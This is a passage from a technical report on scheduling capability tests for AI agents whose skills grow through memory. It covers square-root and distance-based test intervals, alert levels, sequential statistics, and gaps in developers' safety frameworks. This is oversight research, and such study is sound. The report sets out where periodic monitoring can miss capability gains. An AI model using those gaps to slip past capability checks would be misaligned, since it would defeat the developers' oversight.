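For the example agent, set-up and 100 trials at a checkpoint together use as much compute as 120 trials. Suppose the crossing rate is 1 in 2,000 per task, and the developer would use 12 trials' worth of compute to avoid having the agent do one task after crossing the threshold. The best interval is then √(2 × 120 × 2,000/12), or 200 tasks. If the crossing rate were four times as high, the interval would halve to 100 tasks.

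Because the rule takes a square root, errors in its inputs have a limited effect on total cost. A developer who underestimates the cost of delay by a factor of four will test half as often as it should, and its total cost will be 25% above the minimum.

A learning agent's crossing rate usually rises as the agent gets closer to the threshold. If the rate changes slowly, the developer can apply the rule at each point, which gives √(λ(x)d/(2k)) tests per task at task x. Suppose the example agent's crossing rate rises linearly from zero at task 0 to 1 in 500 at task 1,000. With the same d and k as before, the tests fall at about tasks 282, 448, 587, 711, 825 and 932, and the gaps shrink from 282 tasks to 107.

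Planners of cancer screening face the same trade-off between the cost of another scan and the time a tumour can grow undetected. Engineers solve a larger version of this problem. In *Optimal Adaptive Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Systems*, Bismut and Straub (2021) aim to find the strategy with the lowest expected total cost of inspections, repairs and failures over a structure's life.

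One weakness of the square-root rule as a safety rule is that it assumes a test always reveals a crossing. Suppose the developer tests every 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of 5 points, and the agent gains 3 points per 100 tasks. If the developer acts only on a score of 50% or more, the first test after the crossing misses it nearly 40% of the time, and the average delay in detecting the crossing rises from 50 tasks to about 95.

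The rule also minimises an average, so it allows an occasional long delay in detection if tests are expensive enough. Using it requires putting a price on the harm from each task that a dangerous agent completes. A safety case based on inability depends on the agent staying below the threshold, so its test schedule should be based on how far below the threshold the agent is.

### Testing before the agent could reach the threshold

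Let T be the threshold and U an upper confidence bound on the agent's success rate when the developer takes a snapshot. Let g be the fastest plausible growth per task, and R the response time, measured in tasks that the agent completes while people react. If the next test shows that the developer has to act, the safeguards will be ready one gap and one response time after today's snapshot. By then the success rate could have reached U + g(gap + R). Keeping this at or below T requires

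next gap = (T − U)/g − R

A sensible choice for U is the score plus 1.645 standard errors, which the true rate exceeds about 5% of the time. Suppose the example agent can gain at most 4 points per 100 tasks, and responding to a crossing takes as long as 100 tasks. At a score of 20% with a standard error of 5 points, U is 28.2%. The agent would need at least 544 tasks to gain the 21.8 points that separate U from the 50% threshold, so the next test can wait 444 tasks. At a score of 34% with the same standard error, it can wait only 94 tasks.

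| Score | Gap with a 5-point error | Gap with a 2.5-point error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 444 tasks | 547 tasks |
| 25% | 319 tasks | 422 tasks |
| 30% | 194 tasks | 297 tasks |
| 34% | 94 tasks | 197 tasks |
| 38% | None: respond now | 97 tasks |

Halving the error from 5 points to 2.5 always adds about 103 tasks to the gap, which matters little at 20% but more than doubles the gap at 34%. With 2 points of checkpoint noise, a single test day needs about 100 trials for an error of 5 points and about 930 for an error of 2.5. Four test days of 100 trials each also reach 2.5 points if the noise on each day is independent, and they use about half as much compute as the single large test, including set-up.

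Testing on four days takes longer, and the agent may keep working in the meantime. The gap starts when the developer copies the snapshot, so any tasks the agent completes before the results arrive count towards the response time. A developer that can pause the agent as soon as an alarm sounds can reduce the response time almost to zero, which at 34% lengthens the gap from 94 tasks to 194 without extra trials.

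Earlier scores can also tighten the bound. If U was 28.2% at task 0, the success rate at task 100 can't be above 32.2% under the assumed growth limit, even if an unlucky score of 30% at task 100 gives a bound of 38.2% on its own. But a developer that always takes the lower of two bounds will be wrong more than 5% of the time. It should calculate one bound from all the scores, using a model chosen beforehand.

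### Setting alert levels

Near the threshold, the formula leaves no gap between checkpoints. For the example agent with a 5-point error, the gap reaches zero at a score of 37.8%. An agent improving at the fastest plausible rate could then reach the threshold just as people finish adding safeguards. The developer can't run another checkpoint immediately, so it has to act at a lower score. If the shortest workable gap is 50 tasks, that score is 35.8%.

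That figure is an alert level, a score below the threshold that leaves time to act. The developer could set several, each with its own response:

| Score | Upper bound | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 44% | Begin adding safeguards, because another gap would use up the response time |
| 38% | 46% | Restrict the agent's work until the safeguards are ready |
| 42% | 50% | Stop the agent, because the test can't rule out that it has crossed |

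If the agent gains 3 points per 100 tasks and its scores happen to match its true success rate, the rule schedules tests at tasks 0, 444 and 555. The third score is 36.7%, so the developer begins adding safeguards and finishes at task 655. The agent would not have crossed the threshold until task 1,000. The safeguards are ready 345 tasks early because the rule allows for test noise and for faster growth than actually occurred.

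A low alert level also causes false alarms. An agent that stays at 30% would score above 36% on about one test in eight, and the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of tests. The developer can make these alarms less disruptive by choosing a reversible first response, such as restricting network access while retesting the same snapshot.

### Why geometric spacing can fail

As a steadily improving agent approaches the threshold, the gaps between checkpoints need to get shorter, but geometric spacing makes each gap longer than the last.

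The geometric schedule places tests at about tasks 62, 125, 250, 500 and 1,000. At task 500, the example agent succeeds 35% of the time. The distance-based rule would allow a gap of 69 tasks before the next test, but the geometric schedule leaves a gap of 500. If growth continues at 3 points per 100 tasks, the agent reaches the 50% threshold exactly at the next test, which leaves no time to respond. At 4 points per 100 tasks, it crosses at task 875. With the new debugging tool, it crosses at about task 690, and the developer finds out about 310 tasks later. Limiting every gap to 250 tasks would help, but the next test would still come at task 750, about 60 tasks after the agent with the new tool crosses the threshold.

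Geometric spacing is safer when each doubling of experience adds about the same number of points, because growth per task then slows as the agent works. The distance-based rule also lengthens the gaps in this case. But if each doubling adds 7.5 points, the developer has to stop doubling once the upper bound is within 7.5 points of the threshold, or sooner to leave time for a response.

### How fast is the fastest plausible growth?

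The rule depends heavily on the assumed growth limit, and the developer can't measure that limit directly. With a 5-point error and a response time of 100 tasks, different assumptions give these gaps:

| Fastest growth per 100 tasks | Gap at 20% | Gap at 34% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 626 tasks | 159 tasks |
| 4 points | 444 tasks | 94 tasks |
| 6 points | 263 tasks | 30 tasks |
| 8 points | 172 tasks | None: respond now |

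Earlier lineages of the same agent are the best evidence for setting a limit on growth, but the limit should be higher than their average. Suppose agents of this type gain 30 points over 1,000 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points between copies. If their growth follows a bell curve, about one copy in 44 gains more than 40 points, exceeding the limit of 4 points per 100 tasks. About one in 740 gains more than 45. A developer with thousands of customers should therefore choose a higher limit than a developer following a single agent.

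Widely spaced measurements can hide the fastest growth. The website agent in *Hybrid Self-evolving Structured Memory for GUI Agents* gained an average of 3.2 points per 100 attempts on shopping tasks between 1,000 and 2,000 stored attempts. If the whole gain came within 300 attempts, the rate during that stretch was over 10 points per 100.

A limit on the growth rate that the developer measures early may also be too low later. If an agent rises from 20% to a threshold of 50% over 1,000 tasks and its log-odds rise linearly, it gains 2.2 percentage points per 100 tasks at the start and 3.5 near the threshold. For such an agent, the developer should apply the rule in log-odds or use the growth rate expected near the threshold.

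After task 500, the agent with the debugging tool gains 8 points per 100 tasks, twice the assumed limit. If its scores match its true success rate, the developer still tests it at tasks 0, 444 and 555, as before. It scores 39.4% at task 555, and the safeguards are ready at task 655, when its success rate is 47.4%. The margins for noise and response time are large enough to cover the faster growth.

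An unlucky test score can delay the safeguards until after the agent has crossed the threshold. If the score at task 444 is 5 points too low, the rule allows a gap of 236 tasks, so the next test comes at task 680. The agent crosses the threshold at about task 690, but the safeguards don't arrive until task 780, about 90 tasks too late. A score at least this low occurs about 16% of the time.

A limit on the growth rate doesn't protect against a sudden jump either. The developer can subtract an allowance for one jump from the distance to the threshold. With an allowance of 10 points, the gap before the next checkpoint falls from 444 tasks to 194 at a score of 20%. At 34%, the developer has to respond immediately. If an agent could plausibly jump by 10 points overnight, it can't work safely this close to the threshold under any schedule unless the safeguards are already in place.

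The agent's workload also affects the calculation. If users start sending it twice as many tasks per week, a response that used to last 100 tasks now lasts 200. At 34%, this removes the gap even though the agent has learned nothing new.

### Hard maximum gaps and tests after changes

A maximum gap between checkpoints limits the damage if the growth assumption is wrong. The developer can choose the maximum by deciding how fast a growth rate the schedule should allow for. At a score of 20%, a maximum of 250 tasks leaves enough time as long as growth stays below about 6.2 points per 100 tasks. Allowing for 8 points per 100 tasks would require a maximum of about 170 tasks.

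The maximum gap matters most when the agent scores far below the threshold. At a score of 5%, even with a 5-point error, the distance-based rule allows a gap of more than 800 tasks. In that time the agent could acquire a skill that makes the old growth rates irrelevant. The maximum should therefore apply however low the score is, and the developer should set it in both tasks and months so that busy and idle agents are both tested.

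Some changes call for an immediate test, because the old growth limit applied to a different system. These include a new underlying model, an added tool, wider permissions and memory newly shared with other copies of the agent. The developer usually knows about these changes in advance, so it can test the changed agent before letting it resume work.

### What condition-based inspection saves in engineering

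In condition-based inspection, engineers use the state of a structure or machine at one inspection to set the date of the next. They do this mainly to save money, because on a fixed timetable they would inspect sound equipment as often as equipment close to failure.

Castro and Landesa (2024), in *A dependent complex degrading system with non-periodic inspection times*, give a rule much like the distance-based one. They consider a system in which defects, such as corrosion pits or cracks, appear at random times and then grow. The system fails when any defect exceeds a level L. The operator replaces it as a precaution if an inspection finds a defect above a lower level, M. Otherwise the time to the next inspection is

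max(T_r, T kᴺ (1 − W/M))

Here W is the size of the worst defect, N is the number of defects, T is the time before the first inspection, and k is a number below 1. T_r is the shortest time in which the operator can prepare an inspection. As the worst defect grows towards M, the gap between inspections shrinks linearly until it reaches T_r. For example, with T = 400 days, k = 0.9, two defects and a worst defect halfway to M, the next inspection comes after 162 days.

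The distance-based rule is also a straight line, falling to zero at a score of 37.8% in the example. But Castro and Landesa assume perfect inspections, so their formula doesn't allow for measurement error. It does assume that each new defect makes the existing ones grow faster, and uses the factor kᴺ to shorten the gap between inspections. An agent whose new skills help it learn further skills would need a similar adjustment.

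In *Bayesian Multivariate Track Geometry Degradation Modelling and its use in Condition-Based Inspection*, Truong-Ba, Rebello and colleagues apply the method to an 18-kilometre commuter railway in Queensland, Australia. A recording vehicle runs along the track about every three months and measures how far the rails have moved out of position. The operator uses four alert levels. Depending on which one a section of track exceeds, crews must restore its position within three months, a month or a week, or immediately.

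The study kept these levels and changed only the date of the next inspection. Truong-Ba and colleagues first calculated the risk that the existing timetable already accepts, which is the chance that a section just below the first alert level reaches the last one within three months. For each longer wait, they then found the highest reading at which the risk was no greater:

| Vertical deviation below | Sideways deviation below | Longest wait |
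|---|---|---|
| 14 mm | 21 mm | 3 months |
| 11 mm | 18.5 mm | 4 months |
| 9 mm | 16.5 mm | 5 months |
| 6.5 mm | 14 mm | 6 months |
| 1 mm | 8.5 mm | 9 months |

A section with deviations of 8 mm and 15 mm can wait five months. This method doesn't require a price for failure, which the researchers had no data to estimate. A developer could likewise calculate the risk in a schedule its safety board has already approved, then allow longer gaps between checkpoints only where the risk is no higher than that.

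In 2,000 simulated histories, condition-based inspection saved about two or three vehicle runs over ten years, with the same number of repairs and failures. That is 5% to 8% of the roughly 40 runs that a three-monthly timetable requires. The saving is small because the vehicle inspects all 182 sections in one run, so the date of each run depends on the worst section. Repairs also left many sections with fairly large deviations, and the saving was greater when the researchers simulated better repairs.

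A developer can test each copy of an agent separately, so one fast learner doesn't have to mean earlier tests for all the others. The savings could therefore be larger than on the railway. But the railway figures come from a simulation that uses the researchers' own model, which was too optimistic about some sections. When they checked a version with four measurements per section against later inspections, 5.3% of the readings were above the 95% prediction range. With an accurate model, about 2.5% would have been.

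The study also found that track sections deteriorated at different speeds mainly because of random variation, and much less because their average rates differed. Random variation affects the example agent less. If lineages drift apart as a random walk, with a standard deviation of 4 points after 1,000 tasks, allowing for that drift would shorten the gap at 34% from 94 tasks to about 83, and test noise would still be the larger problem.

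An engineer can also revise the rule after each inspection. Bismut and Straub start with a simple rule, such as inspecting whenever the estimated reliability falls below a set level, and choose the level with the lowest expected cost. When new results arrive, they update their model of the structure and choose again for the structure's remaining life. This can't increase the expected cost under the updated model, because the old rule remains one of the options. If the updated model is wrong, the new rule could cost more than the old one.

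Bismut and Straub use simple rules because the full problem is too large to solve. A structure with N parts has 3ᴺ possible actions at each step, since the engineer can leave each part alone, inspect it, or inspect and possibly repair it. They cite earlier work in which simple rules for single components cost only slightly more than the best possible strategy. A developer with only a rough estimate of its agent's growth has even less reason to use a more complicated rule.

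### What triggers a new evaluation under developers' policies

AI companies publish frameworks that describe when they will assess their models for severe risks. If a framework requires a new assessment only when the company trains or releases a model, the company could miss an agent that gains capabilities through its memory.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, schedules checkpoints mainly by date. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. The report must include evidence about each model's capabilities, such as evaluation results. It describes the situation on a date no more than 30 days before publication.

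Anthropic has 30 days to publish an additional analysis between reports after publicly releasing a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. The same deadline applies if it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or from automating AI research.

None of these triggers is defined by training compute or experience gained in use. The next Risk Report would cover an agent with a growing memory if the agent runs on a covered model, but the policy doesn't require the company to test a snapshot of the agent's current memory. Growth in an internal agent could lead to an additional analysis if somebody notices it and "model" includes the agent's memory. Growth alone wouldn't meet the release condition for an agent that is already public.

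Scheduling checkpoints by date also works poorly for a busy agent. When the example agent's users sent it more tasks every month, it was at 38% after three months and reached the 50% threshold after four. A report at three months might leave time to respond if it included a new test, but a report at six months would come two months after the crossing.

Earlier versions of the policy came closer to a distance-based rule. They called for a new evaluation every three months and a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic (2026) reported that its latest evaluations had finished three days late and that the extra time had improved their quality. It lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. It also said that the evaluations in one domain hadn't been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because it couldn't predict such a buffer confidently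 with its methods.

The later version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A developer can use the distance-based rule to put a number on that phrase, but only if it can state how fast capability might grow and how long a response would take.

A company's response to an alarm matters as much as the timing of its tests. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The current version no longer commits the company to following its wider safety recommendations regardless of what its competitors do.

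OpenAI recently acted on an upper bound. Its rules are in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had critical cyber capabilities. After more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold. Waiting for that conclusion would have delayed the warning by 25 days.

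Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version of the framework was coming. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no such version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026.

Two of OpenAI's newer proposals would do little to catch capability gains that an agent makes through memory. One of them, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, called in September for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. An agent that learns by writing notes can improve without such a run.

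The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that at the end of November, OpenAI proposed basing capability thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If evaluators measure it on the model alone, it won't change when an agent fills its memory or writes itself new tools. To detect any resulting gain in capability, evaluators would have to run the other evaluations on current snapshots of the agent.

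For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind used the same reasoning as the distance-based rule when it assumed that a score below its alert threshold would cover later models until the next regular test. This reasoning fails if capability grows faster between tests than assumed. The company's external reviewers couldn't tell whether "AI model" included long-term memory, so it is unclear whether growth in that memory would require a new test.

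Developers also have to fit their own frameworks to public rules. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of those practices. A planner working with a learning agent should check how any such text defines a model, whether the agent's workload can trigger an earlier test, and whether anyone is required to look for capability growth between releases.

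A developer can fill these gaps in its own policy. For the software-maintenance agent, the policy could require testing the complete agent, including its memory and tools, after the number of tasks the distance-based rule allows, after 250 tasks, or after three months, whichever comes first. The policy would also require a test after any change to the model, tools, permissions or memory sharing, before the agent resumed work.

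## Controlling false alarms and revising the schedule

Testing more often shortens the time that a threshold crossing can go unnoticed, but each added test is another chance for noise to cause a false alarm. Suppose an agent never changes, and each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of no false alarms is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the developer will see at least one false alarm about 40% of the time.

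Medical researchers face the same problem when they check a trial's results before it ends. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* cites a 1969 calculation by Armitage and colleagues, which found that testing all the data so far at the 5% level, at five equally spaced looks, gives a false-positive rate of 14.2%. Five independent tests would give 23%. The rate is lower for accumulating data because each look includes the earlier patients, so its result tends to match the earlier ones. The rate still rises with more looks, reaching 37% after 100.

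The right figure for successive snapshots depends on what the developer compares. The table is for an unchanging agent and ten tests at the 5% level.

| Comparison at each checkpoint | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| The new score with a fixed level | 40% |
| The new score with the starting snapshot's score | 29% |
| All the data so far, in ten equal batches | Nearly 20% |

The first row applies to a developer who compares each score with an alert level, because each snapshot gets its own trials. In the second row, the tests share one starting score, and if that score was low by chance, every later snapshot seems to have improved. The last figure comes from McPherson's 1974 work, as described in the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. That figure applies to repeated test days on one snapshot, and more loosely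 to a line that the developer refits through all the scores after each checkpoint.

### Stricter cut-offs for planned tests

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among the tests. It is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap, as in the search for a break date. Pocock (1977), in *Group Sequential Methods in Design and Analysis of Clinical-Trials*, worked out exact results for tests after equal-sized groups of patients. His rule uses the same p-value cut-off at every look, which is 0.0158 for five looks. The O'Brien-Fleming rule is very strict early and relaxes later. Its five cut-offs run from 0.000005 to 0.0417, according to *Sequential methods and trial protocols*.

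Both rules need a fixed number of looks at fixed points. In 1983, Lan and DeMets replaced the list of cut-offs with a function that sets how much of the 5% researchers may use by any point. Let t be the share of the final information collected so far, and α the total error rate. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives α ln(1 + (e − 1)t) as the version that resembles Pocock's rule. The O'Brien-Fleming version, for α = 5%, is 2(1 − Φ(1.96/√t)), where Φ is the normal distribution function. If a look comes late, the researchers put the actual t into the function and recalculate the cut-off.

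The software-maintenance agent has five evenly spaced checkpoints of 102 trials each. The developer refits the line after each checkpoint from the second onwards, which makes four tests for growth. The first few checkpoints span a short range of tasks, so they give little information about the slope. The developer has 5% of the total information after task 250, 20% after task 500, 50% after task 750 and 100% after task 1,000. Without correction, the four tests together would give a false alarm about 15% of the time.

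The next table gives the cut-offs in standard errors. Its other columns give the chance that, by each checkpoint, the developer has detected the agent's growth of 30 points per 1,000 tasks.

| Test after | O'Brien-Fleming type | Growth detected | Pocock type | Growth detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 250 | 8.8 | 0% | 2.87 | 4% |
| Task 500 | 4.38 | 1% | 2.54 | 35% |
| Task 750 | 2.77 | 73% | 2.34 | 86% |
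| Task 1,000 | 1.98 | Over 99% | 2.22 | Over 99% |

The loss of power is easier to see when growth is slower. A single test at task 1,000 has 80% power to detect a rise of just under 18 points. With four tests, power stays just under 80% for the O'Brien-Fleming type but falls to about 75% for the Pocock type and about 65% for Bonferroni. The O'Brien-Fleming type suits a developer who mainly wants a reliable final answer, while one who would act on early growth may prefer the Pocock type and accept the lower power. These figures assume normally distributed errors of a known size. A small pilot can't establish that size, so the real error rates will differ somewhat.

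Medical trials do stop early under such rules. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a Brazilian trial of a procedure for removing clots after a stroke. The first planned look came after a quarter of the 690 patients, with a p-value cut-off of 0.0125. The p-value was 0.004, so the investigators stopped recruiting.

Lan and DeMets's method allows tests at unplanned times only if earlier results don't influence the timing. Moving a test from task 500 to task 600 because the machines were busy is fine, but the distance-based rule breaks this condition because it brings the next test forward after a high score.

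### Looking after every trial

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value only if the sample size was chosen without looking at the data. A confidence sequence removes this condition. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, constructed so that they all contain the true value together with a stated probability, such as 95%. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues construct confidence sequences for a wide range of data in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018). Their work extends the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War.

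Wald's test works like a bet. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a snapshot's success rate is below 50%. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.6 after each failed trial and by 0.4 after each success. If the true rate is exactly 50%, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the rate is higher, the stake shrinks on average and that chance is lower. The evaluator can therefore check the stake after every trial and stop as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of clearing a snapshot whose success rate is 50% or higher.

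For an agent at 20%, this takes roughly 17 trials. For an agent at 35%, the stake would tend to shrink, so the evaluator should have chosen multipliers closer to 1, such as 1.3 and 0.7, and would need about 70 trials. The evaluator has to fix the multipliers before seeing the results they apply to.

This freedom reduces precision. At its narrowest, one common type of confidence sequence extends about 3.0 standard errors on either side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. The method also accounts only for trial noise, so if a bad server setting lowers every score that day, it can quickly raise a false alarm.

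Researchers have begun to use these methods on AI systems. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) combines a confidence sequence with predictions from other models' past answers to choose the next question, so an evaluator can stop once the estimate is accurate enough. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops tests for auditors who choose where to look next based on what they have already found. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) puts an upper bound on the chance of a kind of failure nobody has yet observed, and the bound is valid after every session.

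A developer still cannot pool scores from different checkpoints as if they measured one fixed success rate, because the bet above concerns a single snapshot and a learning agent's success rate changes between snapshots.

### Making the evidence rule out a crossing

The usual test starts from the null hypothesis that nothing has changed and rejects it only if the data are strong enough. This is backwards for a safety claim, which needs evidence that nothing has changed. Suppose the agent scores 34% at one checkpoint and 39% at the next, each with a standard error of 5 points. The 5-point rise has a 95% interval from −9 to 19, so it is not significant, even though the true gain could be as large as 19 points. A developer could make a non-significant result more likely by running fewer trials.

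For a safety claim, the null hypothesis should be that the agent has reached the threshold, and the developer should have to reject it. If the threshold is a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points and the accepted risk of false reassurance is 5%, the agent must score below about 42% to pass. An agent with a true rate of 35% would pass about 91% of the time. A smaller test makes passing harder because the score has to fall further below 50%, which gives developers a reason to run larger tests.

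Reversing the hypothesis also changes how errors accumulate. Suppose the developer stops the agent at the first test that fails to rule out a crossing, and the agent crosses and doesn't fall back. Every clearance before the crossing is correct, and the first test after it has at most a 5% chance of a false clearance, however many tests came earlier. Adding checkpoints therefore increases false alarms but doesn't raise the 5% limit on a false clearance at that first test.

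The risk does build up if the developer makes another attempt after a failed test. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) studies agents that analyse data and keep changing through updates. A bad version is one that too often reports an effect where none exists. If each bad version has a probability η of passing its check, the chance that at least one passes in G attempts is 1 − (1 − η)^G. With η = 5% and ten attempts, that chance is again 40%.

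Sun and colleagues give the r-th update a share 6/(π²r²) of a fixed error budget, so the total never exceeds the budget, however many updates follow. The validator deploys a version only if an upper bound on its error rate, calculated from newly simulated data, is below the limit. In two simulated applications with a 5% target, error rates reached 9.8% and 18.3% without a check and stayed at or below 4.5% with this one. The checked agents kept 82% and 96% of the power that the best choice of valid updates would have given.

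The distance-based rule must also divide its allowed error among the checkpoints, because each gap depends on its own upper bound. For all five bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs 99% confidence, which means using 2.33 standard errors instead of 1.645. Under the earlier assumptions, the gap after a score of 20% shrinks from 444 tasks to about 359. After a score of 34%, it shrinks from 94 tasks to about 9, so the developer would have to respond at once. If each checkpoint uses fresh trials, the guarantee remains valid even though earlier scores determine the dates of later checkpoints.

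### When the agent never succeeds

Many hazardous-capability tests end with no successes at all. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper bound

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains this "rule of three" to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of operations without a complication as proof of safety. After 100 failures, the agent's success rate could still be 3%.

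The same reasoning applies to tests of the evaluation method itself. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) found no false detections among 20 components, which puts an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-detection rate. This counted as safe only because the paper had set a tolerance of 20% beforehand. With a tolerance of 10%, it would have been inconclusive.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that ruling out a harm rate of 1% with a 5% risk of error takes 299 trials without harm. For rarer harms, the number of trials needed quickly becomes impractical. A model that causes harm once in 1,000 prompts is 77% as likely to complete 520 prompts without harm as one that causes harm once in 2,000, so a clean result hardly distinguishes them. Kaur works for the research arm of a security company, but readers can check these calculations themselves.

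A developer can't pool trials from different checkpoints of a learning agent, because the earlier snapshots may have been less capable. If the agent never succeeds in 100 trials at each of five checkpoints, the upper bound on the latest snapshot's success rate is still 3%, not the 0.6% that 500 trials of that snapshot would give.

The agent may also keep what it gains from failed attempts. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalysed a published evaluation that divided a dangerous task into four milestones. An agent started ten times from just before each milestone and failed every time. They calculated how many attempts, counting each try at a milestone, it could make in deployment before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%. At 97.5% confidence, the limit was 185 attempts if every failure sent the agent back to the beginning,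 but only 10 if it kept the milestones it had passed.

An agent with persistent memory is closer to the second case, and may be worse. The calculation assumes that no attempt has a higher chance of success than the tests measured, whatever happened before it. An agent that learns from its failures violates that assumption, which is another reason to test a disposable copy with its memory switched on.

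### A cheap test that decides whether to run the full one

Developers can save compute by running a short test often and the full evaluation only after a suspicious result. Suppose the developer of the example agent runs 25 trials every 100 tasks, and follows up with the full evaluation if 10 or more succeed. If we ignore checkpoint noise, the short test flags an agent with a true success rate of 50% about 89% of the time, compared with about 37% for an agent at 35% and about 2% for an agent at 20%.

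If setting up a test takes as much compute as running 20 trials, ten full tests of 100 trials each use the compute of 1,200 trials, while ten short tests use that of 450. An agent that stays at 20% triggers few full tests, which brings the total to about 470. One that stays at 35% triggers three or four, which brings it to about 890. The saving is largest when the agent is far from the threshold.

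The short test's sensitivity, s, is the chance that it flags an agent that has passed the threshold. If the full test then detects the crossing with probability f, the chance of missing it at one checkpoint is 1 − sf. With s = 0.89 and f = 0.95, that is about 15.5%, compared with 5% for the full test alone.

If misses were independent, the short test would miss the same agent three times in a row with probability (1 − s)³, or about 0.15%. But misses often have a common cause. For example, the agent may have crossed the threshold through a skill that none of the 25 tasks uses, in which case the test misses it every time. Suppose this happens in one crossing in ten, and the short test catches 89% of the rest. Its average sensitivity is then about 80%, so a planner who assumed independence would expect three misses in a row 0.8% of the time. The actual probability is just over 10%.

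This holds whenever sensitivity varies between kinds of crossing, because the average of (1 − s)ᵏ is never smaller than (1 − average s)ᵏ. Running the same short test more often helps very little. Changing its tasks helps more, and so does requiring a full test at the maximum gap regardless of the short-test scores.

The sensitivity figure itself needs evidence. If a developer tries the short test on ten snapshots known to be past the threshold and it flags all ten, the test could still miss up to 26% of such snapshots, by the zero-success formula.

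### Which revisions are safe

A developer can safely change the schedule for reasons that don't involve the scores, such as a new tool or a delayed release, as long as it recalculates any cut-offs. It can also bring tests forward after high scores if it said so beforehand and bases each upper bound on fresh trials with its own share of the error budget. If repeated tests of one snapshot show more noise than the pilot did, the developer can add trials to all the remaining checkpoints. But if it chooses the number of trials by how close the result is to significance, it needs a confidence sequence.

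Retesting only high scores biases the record toward low ones. Suppose an agent's true score is exactly 50%, and a measured score below 42% clears it. A single test wrongly clears the agent 5% of the time. If the developer retests whenever the first score is too high and accepts the second result, the risk rises to nearly 10%. With up to three retests, it reaches 19%.

Retesting only the high scores also biases the record downwards. If an agent's true rate is 38% and the developer replaces every score above 38% with a retest, the average recorded score is 36%. Each retest is unbiased, but first scores that were low by chance stay in the record. Averaging the first score with the retest only halves the bias. The developer can avoid the bias by testing every snapshot the same number of times and keeping all the results.

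Stopping at a high score causes the opposite error, overestimating the agent's performance. Suppose an agent's true score stays at 30%, each test has a standard error of 5 points, and the alarm goes off at 36%. The scores that set off the alarm will average 38%. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* found the same exaggeration in simulated medical trials with ten looks at the data. The true effect was 0.35, but trials that reached significance reported an average of 0.53. A correct boundary limits how often false alarms happen, but it doesn't remove this exaggeration. As with a suspected break in growth, the developer should therefore rely on fresh trials of the same snapshot. Safeguards should stay in place until those trials rule out a crossing at a level fixed in advance.

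In medical trials, a board outside the study team often reviews interim results, and Ciolino and colleagues advise treating the stopping boundaries as guidelines rather than binding rules. A developer can follow that advice to stop an agent before the rule requires it, since this can't increase the risk of false reassurance, but not to let the agent continue after an alarm, which can increase that risk.

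## What the checkpoints in published agent studies could detect

A developer choosing a schedule will probably look at the ones other researchers have used. Several 2026 studies tested agents repeatedly as their memories grew, and some found that the agents got worse after a promising start. Before copying a schedule or relying on such a finding, the developer needs to know how large a change the study could have detected. Seven questions usually settle that:

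1. What did the researchers count as experience: tasks, tokens, memory updates, training rounds or months?
2. When did they test, and why then?
3. How many trials did each test have?
4. How many lineages did they follow, and in how many task orders?
5. Did every checkpoint use the same test tasks, and had the agent learned from any of them?
6. Did anyone retest a snapshot to measure the noise?
7. What is the smallest change the design could detect with 80% power? Few studies report this, but a reader can estimate it from the other answers.

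### Small test sets in SeqMem-Eval

Dong and colleagues built an evaluation framework, SeqMem-Eval, because a single final score can hide what happens to an agent along the way. They tested eight memory methods, plus an agent without memory, on six task sets with two language models. They recorded how often the agent succeeded as it worked (online accuracy) and how well its memory worked on held-out tasks at successive points. They also retried earlier tasks with later memories. Backward transfer is the change in accuracy on an earlier task after a chosen number of further updates. Forgetting is the drop from the best result on that task within the same period.

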